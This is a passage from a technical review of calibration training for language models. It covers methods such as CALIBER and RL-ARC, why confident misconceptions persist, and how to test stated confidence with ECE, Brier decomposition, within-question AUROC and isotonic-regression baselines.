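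The choice of target matters more for the number the model states after answering than for the one it states before reasoning. Before reasoning, single outcomes would be a noisier target than the group's share of correct answers, but both have the same average, so the best number to state is the same. After the model has answered, the group's share is the wrong target. If 75% of the group's answers were correct, it would teach the model to state 75% even after an answer the model could tell was wrong.

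Finlay and colleagues trained two models on math and compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods. The table shows the second number for CALIBER.

| Number stated | Target | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning only | Group's share | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| After the answer only | Group's share | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
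| After the answer only (RLCR) | Outcome | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| Both (CALIBER) | Group's share, then outcome | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

The larger model that stated a number only before reasoning had a very low ECE but an AUROC of 0.508, so it gave nearly the same number to every problem. This may be a failure of training rather than a lack of information, since Kadavath and colleagues could predict fairly well from a trivia question alone whether a model would answer it correctly.

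CALIBER ran into such a failure in early attempts, when the first number collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. All responses to a problem share the same target for the first number, so if the model writes similar numbers in all of them, the rewards for that number are also similar. The rewards for the answer and the second number vary much more and dominate the update. The researchers fixed this by training the first number alone at the start, for 400 of 500 steps with the smaller model and 100 with the larger.

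Out of domain, CALIBER had the lowest ECE of all the methods on trivia and on graduate-level science questions, for both models. But on TriviaQA, the method that states one number after the answer and trains it on the group's share had a higher AUROC than CALIBER for both models (0.840 against 0.809, and 0.868 against 0.857). This target, though wrong in theory, can separate right from wrong answers quite well in practice, probably because most of the difference is between easy and hard questions.

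To test the targets directly, the researchers swapped them. With the smaller model, this made little difference on math, where ECE was 0.024 with swapped targets and 0.028 without. It worsened calibration on unfamiliar questions, raising ECE from 0.082 to 0.128 on TriviaQA and from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA. The larger model did worse with swapped targets on all four test sets, but that comparison is less reliable because the swapped version seems to have had 400 steps of separate training first, compared with 100 for CALIBER.

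The reasoning changed the stated probability only slightly. On unfamiliar questions, the smaller model's stated probability rose by an average of 5.0 points after reasoning when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong, so most of its confidence was already settled once it had read the question.

### RL-ARC: a separate number for the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model to rate its reasoning as well as its answer. Write $c_r$ for its confidence in the reasoning, $c_a$ for its confidence in the answer and $z$ for the outcome. The reward is RLCR's, $z-(z-c_a)^2$, minus an extra penalty:

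$$\Omega=\begin{cases}\lambda_{\text{pos}}\,(c_a-c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

The first line keeps the two numbers close together when the answer is right. The second penalizes confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer, but neither line grades the reasoning itself.

RL-ARC improved on RLCR. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on math, average ECE on six other question sets fell from 0.20 to 0.16, and accuracy rose from 46.0% to 47.3%. AUROC stayed at 0.54, barely better than chance. For Qwen3-8B, ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.17 and AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69.

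The rating of the reasoning probably did not make the difference. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE was 0.15 with only the penalty for wrong answers, slightly better than with both parts, and 0.21 with only the part for right answers. But with that penalty alone, the model does best by always stating 0% confidence in its reasoning, so the rating would carry no information. A simpler explanation is that training the model to lower its confidence in its reasoning also lowers its confidence in its answer, which helps a model that is still overconfident.

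The full reward even favors underconfidence. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and both weights equal $\lambda$, the reward is highest at

$$c_a=\frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)}.$$

When $\lambda=1$ and the model has a 60% chance of being right, it maximizes its expected reward by stating 48%. The extra penalty therefore stops the reward from being a proper scoring rule, and the reward's success depends on the model not learning to maximize it fully.

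### Marking doubt during the reasoning

A confidence number given at the end comes too late to help with the answer, and it doesn't show which step was doubtful. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to state a final number and another to write a special marker whenever it became unsure during its reasoning. A program can respond to the marker by looking up the missing fact before the model answers.

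The final number used the same reward as RLCR, written in a different form. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. For the marker, the rewards were as follows:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

An additional penalty discouraged the model from using the marker more than twice. Apart from that penalty, a model with a chance $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $3.5p$ with a marker and $5p-2(1-p)$ without one. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected reward when $p$ is below about 57%. This makes the marker a coarse kind of stated probability that shows only whether the chance of success is above or below a cutoff the developer set through the rewards.

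After training, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker of doubt rose from 38% to 59% across six sets of factual questions. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, because more responses ended with an answer in the required form (99.9%, up from 58.9%). Among the responses that did, accuracy was about 30% before training and 29% after, so the overall increase doesn't show that marking doubt made the model reason better.

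Training a model to state a final number left most of its internal representations unchanged, while training it to use the marker changed its later layers more.

Guo and colleagues then used the marker to decide when to look something up, and used a probe to screen out false alarms. On their development questions, this system would have triggered a search for 576 of 653 wrong answers, compared with 128 of 848 before training. About 83% of its searches would have been for wrong answers, up from 54%.

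## What do models learn from calibration training, and which errors remain?

Calibration training mostly teaches a model how strongly it favors its answers and how often it is right on questions like those it trained on. Neither is a reliable sign that a strongly favored answer is wrong, so models remain confident in some wrong answers even when every training label is correct. Correct labels do prevent the overconfidence that a model would copy from uncorrected ones.

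### Telling accuracy and consistency apart

A model that knows a subject well is usually both right and consistent, so a confidence that follows one also seems to follow the other. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, separated the two with ten open models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning. Because the options are fixed, the researchers could calculate both quantities from the models' probabilities, without sampling. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability $p$ that it gives to the right option. Its consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities $p_j$ are over the $M$ options:

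$$C=1+\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j\log p_j.$$

This is 0 if the model finds all options equally likely and 1 if it puts everything on one of them, whether or not that option is right. For a question with four options, three cases look like this:

| Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
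| 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

If a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, it is high in the first row and low in the last, but if it tracks the model's consistency, it is the same in both.

Yax and colleagues trained each model to predict its accuracy on a question before answering it. They added LoRA weights and a linear readout at the last layer and minimised the squared error between the readout and the original model's accuracy. The prediction is therefore the readout's output rather than a stated probability, although the target is the same as in relabelling with empirical accuracy.

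The questions came from MMLU-Pro, the medical exam questions in MedMCQA, and arithmetic problems that the researchers generated. No category of question appeared in both the training and test data. For example, the medical models trained on subjects including surgery and pharmacology, and were tested on questions about eyes and skin. The arithmetic test was much closer to its training data. It consisted of multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training data included multiplications by longer numbers and additions of one-digit numbers.

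Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with their accuracy at only 0.04. After training, the readout correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on the held-out categories. Some of this improvement may come from replacing written numbers with a readout.

### Accuracy nearby, consistency elsewhere

Yax and colleagues subtracted the trained confidence's correlation with consistency from its correlation with accuracy. A positive difference means that the confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency.

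| Training questions | Test questions | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Held-out arithmetic | +0.27 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and medicine | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or medicine | Held-out categories of the same set | −0.12 |
| MMLU-Pro or medicine | All sets | −0.13 |

The models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on everything else. For Qwen3.5-9B, trained and tested on arithmetic, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When the same model was trained and tested on medicine, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency.

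A correlation of 0.81 is still high, because most of the answers the model gives consistently are right. Most of the error comes from questions to which it consistently gives the same wrong answer. On many of these its accuracy was close to zero, but its predicted accuracy was never below 25%, the level of random guessing.

This is what a good forecaster would do with limited information. Suppose a model puts 97% on one option on each of many questions. That option is right on 80% of them, and on the rest the model puts 1% on the right option. Its average accuracy is then $0.8\times0.97+0.2\times0.01\approx0.78$. If the model can't distinguish the questions where its favored option is wrong, predicting 78% for every question minimizes its squared error. That prediction matches its average accuracy, so the model can be well calibrated without identifying any of its errors.

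The researchers also measured how far each of the 38,581 test questions was from the 100 most similar training questions, using a model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The greater the distance, the closer the confidence was to consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Some of this correlation may reflect other differences between arithmetic and the other subjects.

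#### Consistency comes first

The models' confidence came to track consistency and accuracy at different times. On MMLU-Pro and medicine, the correlation between confidence and consistency peaked early in training and then stayed stable. Confidence later came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but on held-out categories it continued to follow consistency more closely. The models had learned how accurate they were on particular questions, which didn't help them with new topics. On arithmetic, confidence began to follow accuracy more closely than consistency almost immediately, which Yax and colleagues attribute to how similar the questions are.

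A readout at the last layer might pick up consistency too easily, because the model computes its option probabilities from that same layer, so the researchers retrained all the models with the readout halfway through the network. The difference in correlation was −0.13 on MMLU-Pro and medicine, about the same as before, but on arithmetic it fell from +0.27 to +0.02. This suggests that the models represent something like their consistency by the middle layers, while tracking accuracy seems to depend on later ones.

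### Why confident misconceptions survive

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" in all ten samples when asked for Australia's capital, and "Ottawa" in all ten when asked for Canada's. The wrong answer is as consistent as the right one, and the model may have read both claims many times, since its training text contains popular errors as well as facts. If 90% of the answers it gives in all ten samples are right, a well-trained model states 90% confidence in both.

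A developer with an answer key can label the model's wrong answer about Australia's capital 0%, but memorising that label won't help when the model is asked for Turkey's capital and answers "Istanbul" ten times out of ten. If the model often has misconceptions about capitals, it can learn to be less confident about capitals in general. That would improve its calibration on the topic, but it would also lower its confidence in correct answers, such as "Ottawa" for Canada.

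Xi and colleagues tested such cases in their MMLU experiment. They asked each question with the options in four different orders, so that a model that merely preferred a position, such as the first option, would change its answer. They then sorted the questions by whether Qwen3-14B's most common answer stayed the same. The table shows average confidence, with accuracy in brackets.

| Source of the confidence | Same right answer in every order | Answer depends on the order | Same wrong answer in every order |
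|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated probability | 94% (99%) | 85% (42%) | 89% (4%) |
| Probe | 91% (99%) | 57% (42%) | 67% (4%) |
| Student trained on empirical accuracy | 92% (98%) | 51% (44%) | 65% (7%) |
| Student trained on probe scores | 91% (98%) | 62% (45%) | 69% (6%) |

Every source was more confident in the stable wrong answers than in the answers that changed with the order, although the latter were right more than 40% of the time. If confidence had reflected the chance of being right, it would have been higher for the answers that changed. The high numbers in the last column do not by themselves show a problem, because the researchers selected these questions for their wrong answers, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks overconfident on a group selected this way.

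Training widened the gap between stable right and stable wrong answers from 5 points in the original stated probabilities to 21 points in the student trained on probe scores. This helped somewhat, but the gap was still far too small to identify which stable answers were wrong.

Misconceptions are a substantial part of the remaining errors. On 83 of the 1,502 test questions, the students were almost never right, and these questions account for about a third of their wrong answers. Not all of these failures are misconceptions, because a model can also give a different wrong answer each time. Models learn to predict that kind of failure more easily. On obscure factual questions, where the model's accuracy was below 1%, the student trained on probe scores stated an average probability of only 22% that it was correct.

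Guo and colleagues rewarded the model for an accurate final stated confidence, and this training removed far more of the confident errors. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. But the model got only 35.8% of the questions right, so always stating 36% would have brought that share to zero. The model still did better than that, with a Brier score of 0.166 compared with 0.230 for a constant 35.8%. On difficult questions, then, training can eliminate most confident errors largely because confident answers become rare. Where a model is usually right, as on MMLU, high confidence is usually justified, so its misconceptions get high confidence too.

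#### Larger models and second opinions

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted wrong answers that a model repeated in all of 15 further samples, even if the wording varied. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer other errors, but their number of repeated errors was about the same or even slightly higher, so repeated errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, one model also repeated four of its nine errors in all three extra samples.

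Tan and colleagues then tested how well four methods separated repeated errors from right answers. Agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors. The low scores are almost true by definition, because no answer can be more consistent than one that every sample repeats. P(True), the model's own judgement of its answer, does not have this built-in weakness but reached only 0.53 to 0.75.

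Probes trained on repeated errors from the same dataset did better, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, so a model's activations do hold some information about its misconceptions. When the probes were trained on a different dataset, their AUROC was 0.69 to 0.79, so part of what they had learned was specific to the kind of question.

A second model can help detect errors that the first model repeats. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the answer, trained a probe on its activations and combined this probe with the first model's. This improved detection of repeated errors in all 16 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-14B on trivia, for example, the AUROC rose from 0.851 to 0.933.

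### Transfer to new subjects and new tasks

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether calibration training carries over to other subjects and to a different way of expressing confidence. They trained GPT-4.1-mini on college-level questions, grade-school math and trivia, using the corrected consistency labels described earlier. One version learned to rate its confidence in a single answer. Another learned to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. The training target for comparisons was the question on which the model's samples agreed more, so this task needed no answer key. A third learned both tasks.

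The researchers then asked each version to rate single answers on three datasets it had not been trained on: TruthfulQA, medical cases (MetaMedQA) and legal reasoning problems (LegalBench).

| Test questions | Measure | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | ECE | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Medical cases | ECE | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
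| Legal problems | ECE | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| TruthfulQA | AUROC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medical cases | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Legal problems | AUROC | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training on ratings raised AUROC on all three new sets, but by much less than on familiar subjects (0.05 compared with 0.17). Calibration error (ECE) fell on medical and legal questions but rose on TruthfulQA, although the trained model ranked its answers better there. A correction learned from one mix of questions can be wrong for another, even if the ranking carries over.

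Training on comparisons, in contrast, did not improve ratings. The training data contained no numbers, so it couldn't teach the model a numerical scale, but learning to rank questions might have improved the model's AUROC. Training on ratings did not improve comparisons either. Averaged over the three new sets, the model chose the question with more agreement among its samples in about 60% of pairs before training, 58% after training on ratings, and 67% after training on comparisons.

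Training on both tasks gave the best ratings and raised the figure for comparisons to 73%. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the mixture led the model to use partly shared representations of its uncertainty. They also point to the benefit of larger and more varied training data, so the additional examples may have helped as much as the mixture did. Llama 3.1 70B also gave better ratings after training on both tasks, but it did worse on comparisons than the version trained only on comparisons (66% against 69%).

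#### From delegating to reporting

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* trained Llama 3.1 8B on a game in which the model either answers a question or delegates it. The labels were only "answer" or "delegate", but the training also improved the numerical confidence that the model reported in a separate task.

The Llama study and Steyvers and colleagues used different measures and tasks, so their results may not conflict, though they seem to. The Llama study compared confidence reports with how uncertain the model is among the options when it answers directly, while Steyvers and colleagues compared ratings with the truth. Delegating, like rating confidence, also involves a single question, while a comparison requires the model to weigh two questions against each other.

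The measure used in the Llama study also limits what its result can show about errors. A model that assigns 97% probability to "Sydney", reports high confidence and declines to delegate gets a perfect score for self-knowledge, even if that answer is wrong. The study therefore shows that training improves a model's access to its own uncertainty, which is close to the consistency signal that Yax and colleagues found.

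### Hidden knowledge or learned shortcuts?

These results may mean that models already represent their uncertainty and that training teaches them to use that representation when they state a probability. Alternatively, training may teach statistical shortcuts, such as "I usually get questions about minor footballers wrong", which an outside observer could learn just as well.

Several observations favour an existing representation:

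- **It is present before calibration training.** The untrained Llama 3.1 8B already reported confidence that matched its uncertainty better than chance.
- **Changing it changes behaviour.** In the same study, interventions on the relevant activations altered the reported confidence and left most answers as accurate as before. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* found directions in the activations that track uncertainty among the options and also relate to stated confidence and delegation. Pushing the activations along these directions shifted how often the model delegated. Removing them had weaker effects, so the model probably has other ways to decide.
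- **Training changes little else.** Guo and colleagues found that their original model moved towards high digits at the end of the network for both right and wrong answers. After training, many wrong answers led to low digits, while the model's other representations stayed mostly the same.
- **Some of the learning reaches distant subjects.** Xi and colleagues trained students on trivia only and tested them on the math problems in MATH-500. The student trained on probe scores had an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.718 for the one trained on unchanged numbers. Facts about which trivia topics are hard could hardly explain this.

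The shortcut interpretation is supported by comparisons with outside predictors. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) divides the information that predicts a model's errors into question-side and model-side information. Question-side information, such as the subject and format, is the same for every model. Self-knowledge would require model-side information, such as whether this model has learned the fact, but a predictor can score well using only question-side information.

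*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained one language model to predict whether many different models would answer correctly. It predicted the other models' correctness as well as its own, and it outperformed models trained to predict only their own. This suggests that models don't have much private knowledge of their errors, since such knowledge should have given them an advantage at predicting themselves.

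In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons can hide private knowledge. Models of similar size are right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so one model can predict another's success largely by predicting its own. The researchers trained probes on the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models processed each question. Across all the questions, probes on another model's activations mostly predicted a model's success as well as probes on its own activations did.

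They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% for every model and dataset, but they had none in math. The factual advantage grew in the later layers, as one would expect if it reflects whether the model recalled the fact. So models have some private information about their factual knowledge, but most of what a probe can predict is also available to other models.

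Yax and colleagues separated two signals that a model's stated probabilities can follow, the consistency of its answers and their accuracy. Models learn to follow consistency early in training. This works across subjects and needs only the first half of the network, which suggests that the models already had this information. They learn to follow accuracy late, and it works only on questions similar to the training questions, as a learned shortcut would. Contrary to the usual worry about shortcuts, this one is closer to the truth than the more general consistency signal, which misses confident misconceptions.

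It is less certain that the consistency signal is private, because obscure questions make many models inconsistent, and an outsider could therefore estimate one model's consistency from the question alone. A sharper test would be to train a second model on the same accuracy labels and compare its predictions with the first model's on distant questions that the two models answer differently.

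## How should a calibration-trained model be tested?

A developer should test a calibration-trained model on questions much harder than its training questions, and compare it with the original model after a simple rescaling of the original's stated probabilities. A low expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar questions is weak evidence, because rescaling can often achieve the same and then fail when the questions change.

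| Test | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Compare ECE with the value expected by chance | Noise that looks like miscalibration |
| Split the Brier score into its parts | A good score that comes only from very easy or very hard questions |
| Measure AUROC within each question | A model that recognises hard questions but not its own wrong answers |
| Recalibrate the original model | Training that does little more than rescale the numbers |
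| Use questions with much lower accuracy | A scale that fits only the training questions |
| Reword prompts, shuffle options and ask about rival answers | Numbers that depend on how the user asks |
| Count missing numbers, lost accuracy and grading errors | Apparent gains or losses that have nothing to do with calibration |
| Set a threshold and count the errors | Numbers that lead to bad decisions |

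### How much of the ECE is chance?

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how researchers group the answers. Suppose a model states 60% confidence for half its answers and 90% for the other half, but the first half are right 90% of the time and the second half 60%. If each confidence level has its own group, ECE is 0.30. If all the answers are in one group, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so ECE is 0.

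Many narrow groups cause a different problem, because each holds few answers and its accuracy varies by chance. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) adds groups as long as accuracy keeps rising from one group to the next. That works for most models, but in the example above it would stop at one group and miss the error. Xi and colleagues use ten groups of equal width, while Meyer and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of answers, so their ECEs are not strictly comparable.

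Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite test. If it states 70% for ten answers, it may get six or eight of them right, and ECE counts the gap either way. The average ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance is called the null ECE. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026), a paper on fitting scientific simulations, approximates the chance gap in each group with a half-normal distribution. For groups $B_m$ with average confidence $p_m$ and $N$ answers in all, this gives

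$$\text{ECE}_{\text{null}}\approx\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\sqrt{\frac{2\,p_m(1-p_m)}{\pi\,|B_m|}}.$$

The null ECE is about 0.045 for 500 answers spread evenly over ten groups, and it falls to 0.014 for 5,000 answers. For 500 answers that all have a confidence near 95%, it is only 0.008.

Simulation gives the same quantity without the approximation. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (*Typedbench*, 2026) keep a model's probabilities and draw a random outcome for each answer, so an answer marked 70% has a 70% chance of counting as right. They calculate the ECE on these outcomes and repeat the process 200 times, and the average is the null ECE. For models that output probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, the null ECE ranged from 0.002 to 0.049 with 500 questions.

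*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) uses a stricter reference, the 95th percentile of 300 simulations. In its worked example, two of the four groups of questions had an ECE within this limit, so the data did not justify correcting them.

Sharma and colleagues divide the measured ECE by the null ECE. For a perfectly calibrated model, this ratio is 1 on average, but it can reach about 1.5 by chance. The ratio shows how strong the evidence of miscalibration is, but not how large the miscalibration is. For any miscalibrated model, the ratio grows with the number of questions, because the null ECE shrinks while the real error stays the same. A test report should therefore give both the ratio and the measured ECE.

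Chance affects measured ECE most when a model is well calibrated. Xi and colleagues' probe had an ECE of 0.015 on 10,000 TriviaQA responses, but between 0.028 and 0.053 on ten random samples of 500 responses. The ECE of Qwen3-14B's original stated probability was similar at both sizes, at 0.178 on all the responses and 0.191 on one sample of 500.

The 10,000 responses were ten answers to each of 1,000 questions. Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the responses carry less information than single answers to 10,000 separate questions would. A simulation that draws each outcome independently therefore underestimates the null ECE. Xi and colleagues account for this correlation in their error margins by resampling whole questions.

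### What is inside a Brier score?

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination with the difficulty of predicting outcomes on that set of questions. If $\bar y$ is the model's overall accuracy, the score splits into

$$\underbrace{\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{acc}_m-\bar y)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{base difficulty}}.$$

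The split is exact when all answers in a group have the same stated probability. For example, if a model states 90% for ten answers and 60% for another ten, and gets six right in each group, its calibration error is 0.045, its discrimination is 0 and the base difficulty is 0.24. These add up to its Brier score of 0.285.

Base difficulty is the score of a forecaster who always states the model's overall accuracy. It is highest when the model gets half the questions right, and close to zero when the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Xi and colleagues' results for Qwen3-14B show why this dependence on accuracy matters.

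| Questions and source of confidence | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, stated probability | 0.184 | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.194 |
| TriviaQA, probe | 0.081 | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.197 |
| SimpleQA Verified, stated probability | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.067 |
| SimpleQA Verified, probe | 0.076 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 |

The probe is far more useful on TriviaQA than on SimpleQA Verified, although its Brier score is slightly worse on TriviaQA (0.081 against 0.076). On TriviaQA, a constant forecast scores 0.197, more than twice the probe's score. On SimpleQA Verified, a constant forecast scores 0.061, which is better than the probe, and the probe hardly separates right answers from wrong ones.

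The trained students have the same weakness. The student trained on the probe's average for each question had a Brier score of 0.101 on SimpleQA Verified, where giving the same probability for every question would have scored about 0.07. A developer couldn't choose that probability in practice without knowing the accuracy in advance, but the comparison shows that the student's low score comes from the questions being so hard.

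### Does the model know which answer is wrong?

A high AUROC can mean only that a model knows which questions are easy. AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, and in a normal test almost all of these pairs come from different questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) writes the usual, pooled AUROC as

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{N_{\text{same}}A_{\text{same}}+N_{\text{diff}}A_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{same}}+N_{\text{diff}}},$$

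where $N_{\text{same}}$ is the number of pairs from the same question, $A_{\text{same}}$ is the AUROC over those pairs, and $N_{\text{diff}}$ and $A_{\text{diff}}$ are the same for pairs from different questions. In its experiments, 99.05% of pairs came from different questions. One measure based on token scores had an AUROC of 0.801 on those pairs but only 0.583 on pairs from the same question. The pooled figure was 0.799, so the weak result had almost no effect on it.

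If a test has only one answer per question, it has no pairs of answers to the same question. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that differences in question difficulty alone could then produce any AUROC, however high.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) gives an extreme example with AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. A predictor given only each task's difficulty had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Within a task, its AUROC was exactly 0.5 because it gave every attempt the same score. Predictors that used information from the attempt itself did barely better within a task, at 0.498 to 0.542. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) also compares attempts only at the same step, so that a predictor can't improve its score by using how long an attempt has lasted.

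Xi and colleagues measured both kinds of AUROC for Qwen3-14B, using ten answers per question. The within-question figures include only questions that the model answered correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once.

| Test questions | Probe, pooled | Probe, within a question | Stated probability, within a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.639 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.601 |
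| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.558 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.576 |

Over all four sets, the probe's figure within a question was 0.650, which limits what the probe can do. When Qwen answered each TriviaQA question 32 times, at least one answer was right for 87.9% of the questions. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score gave an accuracy of only 77.8%, compared with 77.1% for the most common answer.

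Whether this matters depends on how the model is used. A model that decides which questions to pass to a person mainly needs to identify the ones it tends to get wrong, and pooled AUROC measures that. Choosing among several answers, or detecting that a particular attempt has gone wrong, requires the model to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

Combining several test sets adds a further distortion. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) explains that one method can rank answers better than another within each set but worse on the combined data, if the other method's scores happen to follow the difficulty of the sets. Reports should therefore give results separately for each set.

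### A cheap rival

Isotonic regression is the obvious alternative to training because it needs only some graded answers. It replaces each stated probability with the accuracy of the answers given that probability. Xi and colleagues also tried a regression on simple features of the response, including its length, its hesitation words and the stated probability. They fitted both regressions on TriviaQA, and the out-of-domain figures are averages over the other three datasets.

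| Method, Qwen3-14B | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, out-of-domain | AUROC, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated probability | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Regression on simple features | 0.042 | 0.858 | 0.332 | 0.697 |
| Student trained on empirical accuracy | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Student trained on the probe's average | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

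On TriviaQA, isotonic regression matched the best student's ECE, so ECE on familiar questions can't justify training. The student's advantage there was in AUROC, which isotonic regression can't raise much because it keeps the stated probabilities in the same order.

Training with empirical accuracy also looks less successful when compared with isotonic regression. The student trained this way cut out-of-domain ECE from 0.542 to 0.227, but isotonic regression achieved 85% of that reduction without changing the model.

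The graded answers used to fit a correction must not appear in the test. Sharma and colleagues, for example, fit their correction on one half of the questions and measure it on the other.

### Questions where the model does much worse

A test set needs many questions that the model gets wrong, because a model that is nearly always right has little room to be overconfident. The original Qwen3-14B was 94% accurate on MATH-500, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 6 points. Its ECE was therefore low there, although the model was badly overconfident on trivia.

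SimpleQA Verified is a severe test for the student models of Xi and colleagues, because their accuracy was above 70% on the TriviaQA training questions but only about 7% on this set. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.310 with isotonic regression and 0.111 for the student trained on the probe's average. If all of that student's error is overconfidence, its average stated probability was about 19%, still more than twice its accuracy of 7.7%.

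A probe's confidence scores can also be miscalibrated on easier questions. When Xi and colleagues applied the TriviaQA probe to MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.864, but its ECE was 0.398. Accuracy was high enough that almost all of this calibration error must be underconfidence.

Testing a model on a different dataset changes the subject as well as the difficulty. Sharma and colleagues varied only the mix of cases, resampling the same customer messages so that 20%, 50% or 80% of them were angry. They asked one small model, Laya, whether each customer was angry. As the share of angry messages rose from 20% to 80%, Laya's average probability of anger rose only from 14% to 36%, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 60%.

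A developer who resamples questions to build a harder test should not choose them because the model being tested got them wrong, since any model looks overconfident on its own mistakes. It is safer to choose questions by topic or by another model's accuracy on them.

### Does the number depend on how the user asks?

A stated probability should stay about the same when the user rewords the request. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers of two models fixed and varied how they asked for the chance that each answer was right. In one version, they asked for the chance that it was wrong and subtracted that from 100%. The probability changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. For 4 to 9% of answers, it crossed 80%, so a system that shows only answers above 80% would have shown the answer under one wording and hidden it under another.

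Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question is a similar check. Xi and colleagues measured how much the stated probability varied across four orders, after removing the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. The standard deviation was 7.2 points for the student trained on empirical accuracy and 3.6 for the one trained on probe scores. It was only 1.8 for the original model, but that model stated about 90% for almost everything, so stability is a good sign only if a model also states higher probabilities for correct answers than for wrong ones.

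A model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers to the same question should total no more than 100%, so adding them up tests whether they are coherent. When Xi and colleagues did this, the original model's total averaged 229% and exceeded 200% on 33.3% of questions. After training on probe scores, the total averaged 138% and exceeded 200% on 13.3% of questions. The trained model is still incoherent, and part of the improvement comes from its lower confidences, because a model that stated 10% for every answer would rarely exceed 100% in total.

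*Beyond Calibration* includes a check on negation that needs no answer key. The model gives the probability that a label applies and, separately, the probability that it does not. The two should add up to 100%, but the sum of the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B wrote was off by 12 points on average. In 12% of pairs, both probabilities were on the same side of 50%. Some of the mismatch can come from random variation between answers, so the researchers also repeat identical questions to measure how much does.

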